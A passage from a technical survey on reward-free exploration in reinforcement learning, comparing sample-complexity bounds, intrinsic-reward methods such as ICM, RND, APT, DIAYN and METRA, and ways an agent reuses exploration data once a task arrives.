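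Ridel and Cohen's bound has the right power of H, and its problem is the added term S²AH⁴/ε. This pays for the stage in which the agent works out how to explore, before it collects the data from which it estimates the transitions. Li and colleagues paid S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε for that stage, because their method runs a learning algorithm afresh many times. Both terms grow only with 1/ε, so the data-collection term, which grows with 1/ε², overtakes them when ε is small. The example with smaller values of ε shows how small it has to be:

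| ε | One known task | Hidden list, Ridel and Cohen | Any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| 0.1 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| 0.001 | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² | 10¹⁴ |

The bound for a list is lower than the bound for any task only when ε is below 1/H, here 0.1, so at ε = 0.2 an agent with a hidden list may as well prepare for any task. The saving comes close to the full factor of S only when ε is at most 1/(SH), here 0.001, or one part in 10,000 of the highest possible value. The algorithm of Li and colleagues comes that close to the full saving at ε = 10⁻¹². These are the best guarantees proved so far, and a better algorithm might need less data. Ridel and Cohen note that a gap to the lower bound remains at low accuracy.

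Chen and Zhang's agent avoids the added term because it can use the list of tasks. It keeps one shared estimate of the transitions and, for each task, an optimistic estimate of the value it could achieve. Before each episode, it draws a task at random and follows the policy that looks best for that task. It then runs the same policies again to gather fresh data, from which it computes a cautious estimate for each task. If the gap between the optimistic and cautious estimates is large, the agent still knows too little about that task and draws it more often from then on. For 100 known tasks in the example, the agent needs about 1.2 × 10⁸ episodes, a twentieth of what it would need to explore for each task separately or to prepare for every possible task. At moderate accuracy, this large reduction has so far been achieved only when the agent knows the tasks during exploration.

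### What the numbers do not predict

These figures are worst-case orders of magnitude, useful for comparing kinds of preparation but not for predicting how long a particular robot will have to explore.

The logarithms that the table omits can be large. Chen and Zhang's guarantee contains the fourth power of a logarithm. With 100 tasks and a permitted failure probability of 5%, that factor is about 55,000 in the example, before multiplying by any constant. Ridel and Cohen's guarantee contains the cube of a similar logarithm, which is about 2,600. The lower bounds in the table have no such factors, so the true worst case for a given environment size could be anywhere in a wide range.

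The figures also depend on the assumptions. Zhang, Du and Ji (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the environment works the same way at every step and scale rewards to total at most 1 per episode. Their algorithm prepares for any task with about S²A/ε² episodes, a number that hardly depends on episode length. Part of the difference from the table is only a change of units, since an error of 0.2 out of 10 becomes 0.02 out of 1. There is also a real reduction, because the agent can combine what it learns about the same door at steps 3 and 4. The example would then need 2.5 × 10⁸ episodes, a tenth of the figure in the table. A known task needs fewer episodes by the same factor, so preparing for any task still takes S times as many.

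In their formula, the number of episodes is proportional to S + log(1/δ), where S is the number of states and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The first term comes from preparing for any task, and the second from the required reliability. With 100 states, cutting the failure probability from one in ten to one in a million raises the sum from about 102 to about 114, so the agent needs only about 11% more data.

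At one action per second, 25 million ten-step episodes take about eight years and 2.5 billion take about 800. Many robots or a fast simulator can shorten this, but only up to a point. According to *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (Barnea, Levy and Mansour, 2026), a number of agents polynomial in S, A, H and 1/ε is enough if they explore in parallel for H rounds. With only ρ < H rounds, the number of agents must grow at least as fast as A^(H/ρ)/ρ, because agents can only aim for states that earlier rounds have taught them how to reach.

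### Environments easier than the worst case

The factor of S compares the worst case for a known task with the worst case for an unknown one. In the worst case, knowing the task helps little because the agent still has to try almost every action to find the rewarding one, but many real tasks are easier.

Suppose that, in the environment with 100 states, the task gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in the starting room, and the agent can stay there by standing still. It tries this for 150 episodes and collects the maximum reward of 10 every time. With 95% confidence, standing still then falls short in at most 2% of episodes. Each shortfall loses at most 10, so the policy's value is within 0.2 of the highest possible. The agent can stop after 150 episodes instead of 25 million, with no data on the other 99 rooms. An agent preparing for any task still has to visit those rooms.

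An instance-dependent bound depends on the particular environment and task, not only on S, A and H. Steier explains that such bounds replace the worst-case factor with a sum weighted by gaps, the differences in value between the best action and the others. The sum can be far smaller when the best policy is well ahead of its rivals. In the robot's workshop task, going left at the first step is worth 2, and going right is worth 0.2 if the robot acts optimally afterward. Detecting a gap of size g takes about 1/g² tries, so the robot needs about 300 times fewer tries to detect this gap of 1.8 than a gap of 0.1. An agent without a task can't use a large gap to stop early, because a later reward may leave the same two actions barely more than ε apart.

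An easy environment can also help an agent without a task. Suppose that every action in the 100-state example has a fixed outcome, and that the agent knows this. It then needs to try each action only once in each state at each step. As long as something within reach remains untried, the agent can plan a route to it, so each episode adds at least one new result. After at most 10,000 episodes, it has a complete map and can plan perfectly for any reward. An agent with a known task could need almost as many episodes if the reward were in the last place it tried, so the worst-case gap of S, which randomness caused, disappears. *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann, 2023) makes coverage itself the objective and studies how the amount of data it requires depends on the environment.

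The saving from knowing the task therefore varies far more than the factor of S suggests. Knowing the task could save almost no data in a deterministic building with a well-hidden reward, but could reduce the data needed by a factor of many thousands when the reward is next to the starting point. A designer who knows the task is easy can reasonably expect a larger saving than the table shows.

### Environments too large to count

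A robot that sees through a camera may face a million or more distinct states. If S is one million and the other numbers stay the same, preparing for any task would take 2.5 × 10¹⁷ episodes. At that scale, an agent has to generalise from states it has seen to states it hasn't.

*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) studies exploration in linear Markov decision processes. The designer describes each pair of state and action by d numbers called features, such as the slope of the floor or the distance to the nearest wall. The probability of each next state is a weighted sum of these features, and so is the reward. The weights are unknown but are the same for every state and action, so the agent can use data from a few places to predict how it will fare in others. It explores by rewarding itself for reaching states and actions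 whose features are poorly covered by its data.

Their algorithm needs about d³H⁶/ε² episodes, regardless of the number of states and actions. With 20 features, ten steps and ε = 0.2, that is 2 × 10¹¹ episodes, about a million times fewer than 2.5 × 10¹⁷. The guarantee covers any number of later tasks, as long as each reward is a weighted sum of the features.

In *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022), Wagenmaker and colleagues cut this to d²H⁵/ε², or 10⁹ episodes for the same 20 features. They also prove that an agent that knows its task from the start needs at least d²H²/ε² episodes in the worst case. The number of episodes therefore grows with the number of features at the same rate whether or not the task is known, although the two bounds still differ by a factor of H³.

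The gap closes partly because a known task needs more data in linear models than in tables. A table of states and actions is itself a linear model with one feature for each state-action pair, so d = SA, which is 1,000 in the 100-state example. In a table, the data needed grows with SA = 1,000 for a known task and S²A = 100,000 for an unknown one. For linear models in general, it grows with d² = 1,000,000 for both. The general class includes environments that are harder than any table of the same dimension, and in those the agent must learn nearly everything even for one task.

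Restricting rewards to weighted sums of features is a strong limitation for an agent that must handle any task. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zhou and Gu, 2021) avoids it by assuming a linear mixture model instead. The designer has d candidate descriptions of how the environment works, for example simulators with different amounts of friction, and the real environment is a blend of them in unknown proportions. Once the agent has learned the proportions, it can plan for any reward. The better of the paper's algorithms takes about H⁴d(H + d)/ε² episodes, which is 1.5 × 10⁸ for 20 candidates, and the paper proves that at least H²d/ε² are necessary. This approach requires someone to have already supplied candidates whose blend matches the real environment.

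Both models assume that the features carry information about where actions lead. Wang and colleagues also examine the weaker assumption that only the optimal value function is a weighted sum of the features. Such features can express how much total reward each action can bring for the task at hand, but they don't describe the transitions. Under this assumption, an agent without a task needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H, even if every action has a fixed outcome. With fixed outcomes, an agent that knows its task needs only a polynomial number.

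This is because an agent exploring without rewards sees only where its actions lead, and the features don't help it carry that knowledge from one state to another. When the agent has a task, it learns something about the weights from every reward, and through them about states it has never visited. If the number of episodes needed doubled with each step, a task of 100 steps would require about 10³⁰ episodes.

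Wang and colleagues find that a polynomial number of samples is again enough if the agent can place a simulator in any state and try an action there, provided that each action in a given state always has the same outcome. The agent no longer has to find its way to each state, which is the part that takes exponentially long. A robot in a real building can't be placed in any state at will, so under this assumption exploring without a task would have to happen in simulation.

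Most agents built today use neural networks, which learn their own features from data, and none of these bounds was proved for learned features. Steier warns that applying the linear bounds to arbitrary network features can give false confidence, and suggests fitting value functions to data from a random policy and measuring their prediction errors on held-out data. If the errors grow with the horizon, the features don't describe the environment well enough for the bounds to apply.

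## Rewards that make a neural agent explore without a task

A robot that steers by camera can't count its visits to each state or practise reaching the states one by one. Neural agents instead explore by maximising an intrinsic reward, which they compute from their own observations. Ridel and Cohen's bonus of 1/(c + n) is one example, but it needs the visit count n. Neural versions replace the count with a quantity that a network can estimate for an image it has never seen. Training an agent on such a reward alone, before it has a task, is called unsupervised pretraining.

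*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) compared eight intrinsic rewards on simulated robots, keeping the rest of the agent the same. An encoder turns the camera image into a short list of numbers, z. A critic network estimates how much intrinsic reward will follow each action, and an actor network learns to choose the actions that the critic rates highly. The eight rewards fall into three families: knowledge, data and competence.

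### Knowledge: rewards for what the agent cannot predict

In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, the agent trains a network g that takes the current encoding z and the action a and predicts the next encoding z′. The reward is proportional to the squared error:

r = ‖g(z, a) − z′‖²

The reward is close to zero in a corridor that the robot has walked many times, where its predictions are good, and high behind a door it has never opened, where they are poor. As g improves, familiar places lose their reward and the robot moves on.

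Rewarding prediction error stops working when outcomes are random. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 by coin flip. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 however long the robot watches. Once everything else has become predictable, the robot gets the most reward by staying in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

One remedy is to train several predictors and reward the agent when they disagree. Laskin and colleagues use five in their experiments, and the reward is the variance of the predictions, Var{gᵢ(z, a)}. In an unfamiliar place the predictions differ. In front of the screen the predictors all learn to predict 0.5, so the variance falls to zero and the robot leaves. But networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, and then the robot leaves a place it doesn't yet understand.

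Random network distillation (RND) trains a network g to match the output of a second network g̃, whose random weights never change, rather than to predict the environment. The agent's reward is the error ‖g(z, a) − g̃(z, a)‖². A large error means that the agent has seen few similar inputs, so the reward is a rough substitute for a visit count. According to Laskin and colleagues, RND can suffer from the noisy-TV problem too. For example, a screen that keeps showing new random images would keep supplying inputs that g has not been trained on.

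### Data: rewards for going where records are sparse

Methods in the data family try to maximise the entropy of the visited states, the measure of evenness that Hazan and colleagues used. Entropy depends on the probability of each state, which a camera robot doesn't know, but it can estimate how crowded a region is from the distances between its records. The reward in Active Pre-Training, or APT, is proportional to

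r = Σ log ‖z − zⱼ‖,

where the sum runs over the records zⱼ nearest to z. If the nearest records are far away, the robot is somewhere it has seldom been. Laskin and colleagues used the 12 nearest neighbours, and searched for them in a random sample of about a thousand records because searching all of them is slow. A related method, ProtoRL, measures distances to 512 typical encodings that it learns as it goes.

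These distances depend on the encoding, so the robot gets no credit for differences that the encoder leaves out and full credit for differences that will never matter to anyone. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) points out that a robot may keep finding new joint angles without ever exploring its surroundings. The paper reports that methods from both the knowledge and the data families fail to cover the states of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot described by 29 numbers. Even if each number had only three distinguishable settings, there would be about 7 × 10¹³ combinations. An agent that saw a new combination at every step for two million steps would see about one in 34 million of them.

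### Competence: rewards for skills that can be told apart

DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", trains a set of behaviours, or skills, as well as collecting data. The agent draws a label w at random, say one of 16, and feeds it to its policy as an extra input. Another network, the discriminator q, looks at the encoding and guesses the label. The reward is

r = log q(w | z) − log p(w),

where p(w) is the chance of drawing that label. If the discriminator can only guess, q is 1/16 and the reward is zero. If it is certain and right, the reward is log 16, about 2.8. The policy and the discriminator improve together until each label produces its own behaviour. The average reward is an estimate of the mutual information between label and state, which is how much the state reveals about the label.

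A robot can get the maximum reward by standing still in 16 slightly different poses, since a good discriminator can tell them apart perfectly, so it has no incentive to go anywhere. Park and colleagues explain that mutual information does not account for distance, so two poses a centimetre apart count as much as two at opposite ends of a building. A method called APS adds the nearest-neighbour reward of APT to make the skills reach farther, so it shares that reward's weakness with joint angles.

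### The sense in which pretraining is a hedge

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether skills that maximise mutual information are the best preparation for an unknown task. They described each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's expected reward is the average of the state rewards, weighted by these shares.

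Each policy's shares can be plotted as a point. An agent that mixes two policies can reach any point on the line between theirs, so the achievable points form a polytope, a solid shape with flat sides and corners. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the shares, so it is always highest at some corner, and each corner is best for some reward. An agent with a skill at every corner would therefore have an optimal policy for any reward of this kind.

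A small example shows how far skills fall short of that. A robot chooses one of four doors and stays in the room it reaches, for so long that the time before the choice hardly counts:

| Door | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 70% | 30% |

All four doors are corners. If room A is worth 0, room B 0.5 and room C 1, door 4 is the best choice, yielding 0.65 while the others yield at most 0.5.

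Mutual information is the average divergence of each skill's shares from ρ̄, the average shares across all the skills. For a skill with shares ρ, the divergence is Σ ρ(s) log(ρ(s)/ρ̄(s)), which grows as ρ differs more from ρ̄. To maximise mutual information, the agent gives probability only to the policies furthest from the average. With the four doors, it chooses door 1 with probability 3/9, door 2 with 4/9 and door 3 with 2/9. The average is then 4/9 of the time in A, 4/9 in B and 1/9 in C. Doors 1, 2 and 3 each diverge from this average by 1.17 bits and door 4 by only 0.89 bits, so the agent never learns door 4 as a skill.

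Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, barring ties, an agent learns at most as many distinct skills as there are states. There can be as many corners as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 100 states and ten actions, an environment could have up to 10¹⁰⁰ corners, but the agent would learn at most 100 skills. Picking the best skill once the task is known will therefore often give a poor result.

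The average of the skills is more useful, because maximising mutual information is equivalent to choosing the average that minimises the distance to the furthest policy. In the example, the furthest doors are 1.17 bits from this average. If the robot spread its time evenly over the three rooms, doors 1 and 2 would be 1.58 bits away.

Eysenbach and colleagues relate this to tasks. An agent starts from some distribution of state visits, learns the reward, and moves to a new distribution. The objective adds the agent's regret, meaning how much reward it still loses compared with the best policy, to the divergence of the new distribution from the old. Starting from the average of the skills' distributions minimises this sum for the worst possible reward.

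In the proof, the agent can always move all the way to the best policy, which leaves no regret, so its only loss is the divergence. An adversary can force this move by making the reward so large that any remaining regret would exceed that divergence. The worst-case loss from a starting point is therefore its divergence from the furthest corner, and the average of the skills makes that as small as possible. By pretraining this way, the agent gives up being close to any one task to limit its loss on the worst one.

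The weak point is the divergence used to measure how hard it is to adapt. Eysenbach and colleagues call this measure idealised because it treats the agent as able to move directly to a new distribution of visits. A real agent changes its network's parameters and would probably have to explore to find out how each change affects where it goes. Like DIAYN's reward, the divergence also does not distinguish between crossing a building, which may take a robot minutes, and shifting its pose, which may take a fraction of a second.

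### Skills that travel

METRA, the 2023 method of Park and colleagues, puts distance into the reward. The agent learns a map φ that places each state at a point in a space with few dimensions, and each skill w is a direction in that space. The reward for moving from state s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · w,

subject to the rule that two states one step apart may lie at most 1 apart on the map. Added up over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving (φ(s_end) − φ(s_start)) · w. A robot that holds a pose, or wiggles and returns to it, earns nothing. With w of length 1, a robot that travels steadily for 200 steps in the chosen direction earns up to 200.

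The rule lets two states be far apart on the map only if the robot needs many steps to get from one to the other. Positions in a building can be that far apart but leg angles mostly can't, so a map with few dimensions mostly represents positions. Park and colleagues report that METRA was the first such method to find varied ways of moving for a simulated quadruped and humanoid observed only through a camera. Because the map leaves out a lot of detail, METRA is less promising for tasks that depend on the exact position of a finger.

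Park and colleagues credited METRA's success to its switch from mutual information to a distance-based measure. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) shows that METRA can still be explained as a form of mutual-information learning, and introduces a mutual-information method, Contrastive Successor Features, that matches its performance. This suggests that mutual information was not itself the obstacle and that much depends on how an agent learns its representation.

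Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly changes what separates one skill from another. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, reward a skill for reaching regions that the other skills have not explored, and add a count-like bonus for exploring within each skill. *AMPED* (2025) also tries to balance exploration against the diversity of skills. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) builds symmetry into the agent. Turning Ant by 90 degrees doesn't change how it walks, so what it learns about walking north also applies to walking east. With this addition, the agent covered more ground than METRA with less data in two simulated environments. Coverage was measured as the area the robot walked over, which suits methods of this kind but is little evidence of how well they would handle objects.

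Other recent work uses pretraining differently or omits it. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) uses METRA or DIAYN to fill an initial library of skills and then explores further with them, which gave better results on its three test tasks than either method alone. Wayfarer, the agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), has no separate pretraining phase and learns its skills while pursuing its task, so the task influences which skills it learns. This may make the skills more useful for that task, but it loses the hedge against other tasks. None of these results is broad enough to show which objective is strongest.

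### Busy without being prepared

An agent that maximises an intrinsic reward perfectly may still learn little that a later task needs. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) isolate this problem by leaving training aside and working out mathematically which policy is best for each reward. Any failure they find therefore comes from the reward, not from a poorly trained network.

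They suppose that the agent is in one of several possible worlds, each a full description of how the environment responds, and doesn't know which. They compare policies by the records each collects. Policy P explores at least as well as policy Q if someone with only P's records and coin flips could generate records like those Q would have collected. The method must work in every possible world, without any hint about which is the real one, and P may run for longer than Q. If Q's records also can't be used to reproduce P's in the same way, P strictly dominates Q.

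The shortfall is the error of the best reconstruction in the worst world, measured as the largest gap between the real and reconstructed records in the probability of any event. If the shortfall is at most 0.1, then in any later decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, using the reconstructed records instead of the real ones lowers the expected payoff by at most 0.1.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once, after an unknown delay, or never. The agent first makes a permanent choice between inspecting and playing. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then goes blank. If it plays, the display stays on and shows a digit and a randomly chosen colour after each button press, following a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

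Inspection strictly dominates play. An inspecting agent can reproduce everything a playing agent would have seen, because it hears the same alarm and can simulate the display with coin flips. A playing agent that has heard nothing so far can't tell an alarm that will never ring from one that will ring later. Whatever probability it gives to the alarm ringing, it is wrong at least half the time in one of those two cases, so its worst-case error stays at 1/2 however long it waits.

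Viteri and colleagues then work out what agents with familiar rewards do at this machine:

- *Counts.* The agent earns 1/√(n + 1) for an observation it has already made n times. After inspection nearly every observation is the same blank, while the display keeps producing different ones. Over 10,000 observations an inspecting agent collects at most 202, and a playing agent can collect at least 278. For any run of 64 observations or more, every best policy plays.
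- *Surprise.* The agent earns −log₂ q for an observation that it expected with probability q. The first observation is worth an average of two bits either way, because inspection and play each have four equally likely results. After that the random colour is worth another bit each time the display is on, so the agent plays.
- *Empowerment.* The agent earns more the more its actions influence what it will observe later, a quantity that *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) uses for pretraining. Its buttons affect only a display that is on, so again it plays.

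The playing agent never becomes prepared for a task, however long it runs. It keeps collecting observations that are rare, surprising or under its control, but it learns nothing about the world from them apart from what it hears of the alarm.

Rewards from the data and competence families can each fail to make an agent investigate a hidden fact. Suppose one action takes the agent to room 0 or room 1 depending on the hidden fact, and another takes it to either room by coin flip. In any given world, the first action always leads to the same room, while the coin flip spreads visits evenly. An agent that maximises the entropy of its visits therefore always chooses the coin flip and learns nothing about the hidden fact. In a similar example for DIAYN, the agent can make two skills perfectly distinguishable by sending them to two marked rooms, and in every best solution it checks the hidden fact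 at most half the time.

### Rewards for changed beliefs

An agent does better if its reward depends on how much an observation changes its beliefs about which world it is in. The random colour doesn't change these beliefs, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. Viteri and colleagues study four such rewards. At the alarm, all four lead the agent to inspect if it discounts later rewards at any constant rate.

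They come apart in an example with 16 equally likely worlds, which four yes-or-no facts tell apart. The agent can learn all four facts at once, or three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Without discounting, it earns:

| Reward for each change of belief | Four facts at once | Three facts, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change | 0.94 | 0.44 |
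| Hellinger distance (change in square roots of probabilities) | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3 |

With the last two rewards, the agent earns more from three small steps than from one large one, so it permanently gives up the fourth fact. Information gain and squared change avoid this because their expected totals depend only on the agent's final beliefs.

With those two rewards, a policy that explores strictly better always earns a strictly higher total if there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability, and it adds up rewards without discounting. The proof uses the fact that if the average error across worlds is small, the error can't be large in any one world. For example, if every world has a probability of at least 1%, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.1 in the worst world.

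This reasoning fails for the alarm because its delay can take infinitely many values. With unlimited time and no discounting, an agent that plays gains the same two bits in total as one that inspects, so information gain no longer gives it a reason to inspect. How much this matters depends on whether one trusts the agent's prior beliefs, which in this example make long delays very unlikely. After ten silent checks, the agent thinks there is only a 0.1% chance that the alarm will ring. If its prior beliefs are right, it has lost almost nothing by not inspecting. But if an adversary can choose the delay, the agent is still as badly off as at the start.

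All of this assumes a complete list of possible worlds and exact belief updates, which no camera robot has. Disagreement between networks is a similar, more practical reward that also falls to zero on known randomness, but five networks only crudely approximate a list of worlds.

Viteri and colleagues also tested an agent that planned directly for low reconstruction error in 22 small environments, each with four or eight possible worlds. The agent acted for three steps, and they judged it by how well its records could reproduce the hardest four-step policy. It beat an agent with the squared-change reward in 18 cases, tied in two and lost in two. They designed this comparison after looking at the cases, and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins, so they do not claim that the approach is better in general.

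In some environments, no exploration reward can prepare an agent for every task. Suppose there are two hidden facts, and the agent can learn only the one its first action reveals. Whichever it learns, it is unprepared for a task that depends on the other. An agent that knew its task would know which fact to learn, but an agent without a task can only pick one or choose at random.

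## What the agent reuses when the task arrives or changes

An agent's performance on a task depends on what it kept from exploring. It may keep its trained network, the records of where its actions led, or a model learned from those records. What it kept also determines how much work it will need to do if the task changes again.

### A policy to fine-tune

The simplest method is to reuse the trained network. The agent first trains on an intrinsic reward, then continues training from the same weights on the real reward. A robot that has already learned to balance should learn to walk sooner than one that has not.

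Laskin and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots with four tasks each. A two-legged walker had to stand, walk, run or flip; a four-legged robot had to stand, walk, run or jump; and a robot arm had to reach one of four corners. Every agent explored for two million steps without a reward and then trained on each task for 100,000 steps. Its score was expressed as a percentage of the score of an agent that had trained on the task's own reward for two million steps.

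The best methods reached 40–70%. Pretraining saves no steps for a single task, since 2.1 million steps with pretraining gave a worse result than 2 million without it. For all four tasks on one robot, the pretrained agent takes 2.4 million steps instead of 8 million, and only 400,000 of them need a reward. Pretraining in this form is therefore worthwhile only for several tasks, and only if weaker results are acceptable.

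When the agents received joint angles and positions directly, an agent that began its 100,000 steps with random weights did about as well as most of the pretrained ones. With camera images, it did worse than they did. Laskin and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the benefit of pretraining comes from learning a useful encoding of images, which the network would otherwise have to learn at the same time as the task.

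Laskin and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of each agent saved after 100,000, 500,000 and one million steps of pretraining. In 9 of 18 comparisons, the score stayed flat or fell with longer pretraining. One likely reason is that the agent starts each task without the data it collected while exploring, so only its latest weights carry over. Intrinsic reward fades for anything the agent can already predict, so a robot might learn to walk early, then spend a million steps on somersaults and end up with a network that is mostly good at somersaults.

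Methods that learn a set of skills did worst overall, and Laskin and colleagues suggested that better fine-tuning might especially help them. *AMPED*, from 2025, adds a network that picks a skill at every step of the new task and learns from the task's reward which skill works best in which state. The paper reports statistically significant gains over seven earlier methods, including DIAYN, RND and APT, on the same 2021 benchmark.

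The paper also calculates how many episodes are enough to identify the right skill. Suppose any two skills differ by at least d in where they spend their time, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best skill differs by e from the ideal policy for the task. If Δ = d − 2e is positive, then

n ≥ (2/Δ²) × (S log 2 + log H + log(1/p))

episodes are enough to pick the best skill with probability at least 1 − p. Take 100 states, ten steps and a 5% chance of failure. If the skills are 0.8 apart and the best one is 0.1 from the ideal, the formula gives about 415 episodes. If the best one is 0.3 from the ideal, it gives about 3,700. Distinct skills are easier to choose between, provided that one of them is close to what the task needs.

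However, the formula requires episodes from the ideal policy, which an agent with a new task doesn't have. It would suit cases where a person demonstrates the task. Otherwise the agent has to find the right skill by trial and error, as it does in the paper's experiments.

### Records with new rewards

An agent that keeps records of its exploration can reuse all of them when the task arrives. Each record holds a state, an action and the next state. A program uses the task's reward function to add a reward to every record, which is called relabelling, and an offline learner then trains on the completed records. The same record from a robot might get a reward of 1 for "stand" and 0 for "run", so one set of records serves both tasks.

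In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) gathered a million reward-free steps with each of the eight explorers that Laskin and colleagues had compared, and with one that acted at random. They also trained an agent to make the two-legged walker stand and kept all its training data. They then used both kinds of data to learn standing, walking, running and flipping. The standing agent's data worked well for standing but poorly for new tasks, and on average the data from one reward-free explorer, ProtoRL, gave results 106% better.

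Yarats and colleagues mixed the two kinds of records in different proportions, keeping the total at a million steps. When a quarter of the data came from the explorer, an ordinary learner did nearly as well on new tasks as it did with exploratory data alone.

Giving one agent both a task reward and a novelty reward was less reliable. A learner could use data from an agent rewarded for standing and novelty to learn walking, but data from an agent rewarded for running forward and novelty was much less useful for learning to run backward. A robot has to stand in order to walk, whereas running forward and running backward involve very different states, and the task reward kept the agent in the states it needed for its own task.

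Longer exploration also improved results more when the agent reused its records than when it fine-tuned a policy. Yarats and colleagues varied the walker's exploration from 100,000 to ten million steps, and results improved for all nine explorers. On running, the gains levelled off before the robot reached the best possible score. The test covered only one robot and two tasks, so the comparison with the 18 mixed results above is loose, but it fits the explanation that a policy forgets earlier experience that the records preserve.

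The choice of learner also matters. An offline learner can overrate an action missing from its data, and it can't correct the error by trying the action. Most offline methods reduce this risk by staying close to the recorded behaviour. That restriction hinders learning from exploratory data, because the explorer wasn't pursuing the task and its behaviour is a poor model to copy. In the experiments, TD3, an ordinary algorithm without this restriction, usually beat three methods designed for offline learning. Yarats and colleagues suggest that varied data reduce the overrating and let the learner combine useful pieces of different episodes.

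Exploring too widely can also make the data less useful. When a robot arm had to reach a target, data from random actions worked better than data from any of the eight explorers. The explorers had moved the arm to positions outside its workspace, where there was no reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting point.

*The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2022) compares explorers with a stronger baseline, an agent that collected its data while training on the task used for evaluation. The comparison covers 14 tasks, with five million steps of data for each agent. The table shows typical scores, out of 1,000, for a learner trained on each agent's data. The harder version of the ball task has rarer rewards and more restricted starting positions.

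| Task | Best explorer | Random actions | Agent trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 978 | 943 | 986 |
| Catch a ball in a cup, harder version | 965 | 0 | 975 |
| Reach a small target | 782 | 428 | 752 |
| Walker: stand | 627 | 298 | 993 |
| Walker: walk | 456 | 147 | 980 |

Outside the walker tasks, data from the explorers was nearly as good as data collected for the task. The column for the best explorer overstates their performance, though, because it reports the result of whichever explorer did best on each task, and someone who doesn't know the task can't choose the explorer that way. Averaged over all the tasks, random actions came very close to the curiosity methods. With fewer than 100,000 steps of data, even knowing the task helped little.

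The walker results are surprising because Yarats and colleagues nearly solved both standing and walking with a fifth of the data. The learner probably accounts for some of the difference. Lambert and colleagues used one of the guarded offline methods that did worse than TD3 on exploratory data, and they note that their results may reflect limits of the learner as well as the quality of the data. The score of 456 is therefore weak evidence that reward-free data can't teach a robot to walk.

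Lambert and colleagues also measured the effect of changing the task. For a simulated finger and for a point moving around an arena, they trained one agent to reach a goal and then used its data to learn to reach other goals, which generally required moving further from the original. The data worked best for the agent's own goal, but on a slightly different goal they could be worse than data from an explorer that had no goal. Results varied a lot between goals, so the explorers were not a dependable choice either.

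### Records that nobody can score

Relabelling needs a reward that a program can compute from the records, but often a person would have to watch each recording and score it. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take the example of a robot learning to cut an onion. Its owner has a few scored attempts and many unscored records of related jobs, such as picking up an onion or cutting a carrot. The researchers propose giving every unscored record a reward of 0, the lowest possible.

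Counting unscored records as zero reward can make the robot learn the wrong action, depending on which actions those records contain. Suppose the robot compares two grips on the knife, which earn 0.8 and 0.5 on average. It has 1,000 scored records and 9,000 unscored ones, and both sets contain the two grips in equal numbers. With the zeros included, the averages drop to 0.08 and 0.05. The better grip still has the higher average, and the robot has ten times as much data on where its actions lead. Now suppose all 9,000 unscored records show the better grip. Its average falls to about 0.04 while the other grip's stays at 0.5, so the robot learns the wrong one.

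Yu and colleagues show that the error from limited data grows with the square of the task's length, while the bias from filling in missing scores with zeros grows only in proportion to it. Filling in zeros is therefore more useful in long tasks with many unscored records. To limit the bias, they also give more weight to unscored records whose actions look good on a cautious estimate. In simulated locomotion, navigation and manipulation, their method often did better than methods that first learn to predict the missing scores.

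This method was not designed for reward-free explorers, and it is unclear how well it would suit them. An explorer's records rarely resemble the scored attempts, which makes the bias worse. But most of what an explorer does would score close to 0 on any particular task, so most of the false labels of 0 would be nearly right.

### A model for planning

The robot in the four rooms turned its records into a table of where each action leads, and it could then plan for the cellar task or any other. A world model is a neural network that does the same job as that table. It predicts the agent's next observation from its current observation and an action, so the agent can simulate actions without taking them.

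Plan2Explore, which Ramanan Sekar and colleagues published in 2020, uses a learned model of the environment both to explore and to learn the task later. While the agent has no task, it imagines the results of many actions and favours those on which several predictors disagree. This leads it towards unfamiliar places before it has visited them, whereas an agent that is rewarded for novelty only after reaching a place must first find it by chance. When the agent receives a reward function, it can learn a policy entirely inside the model.

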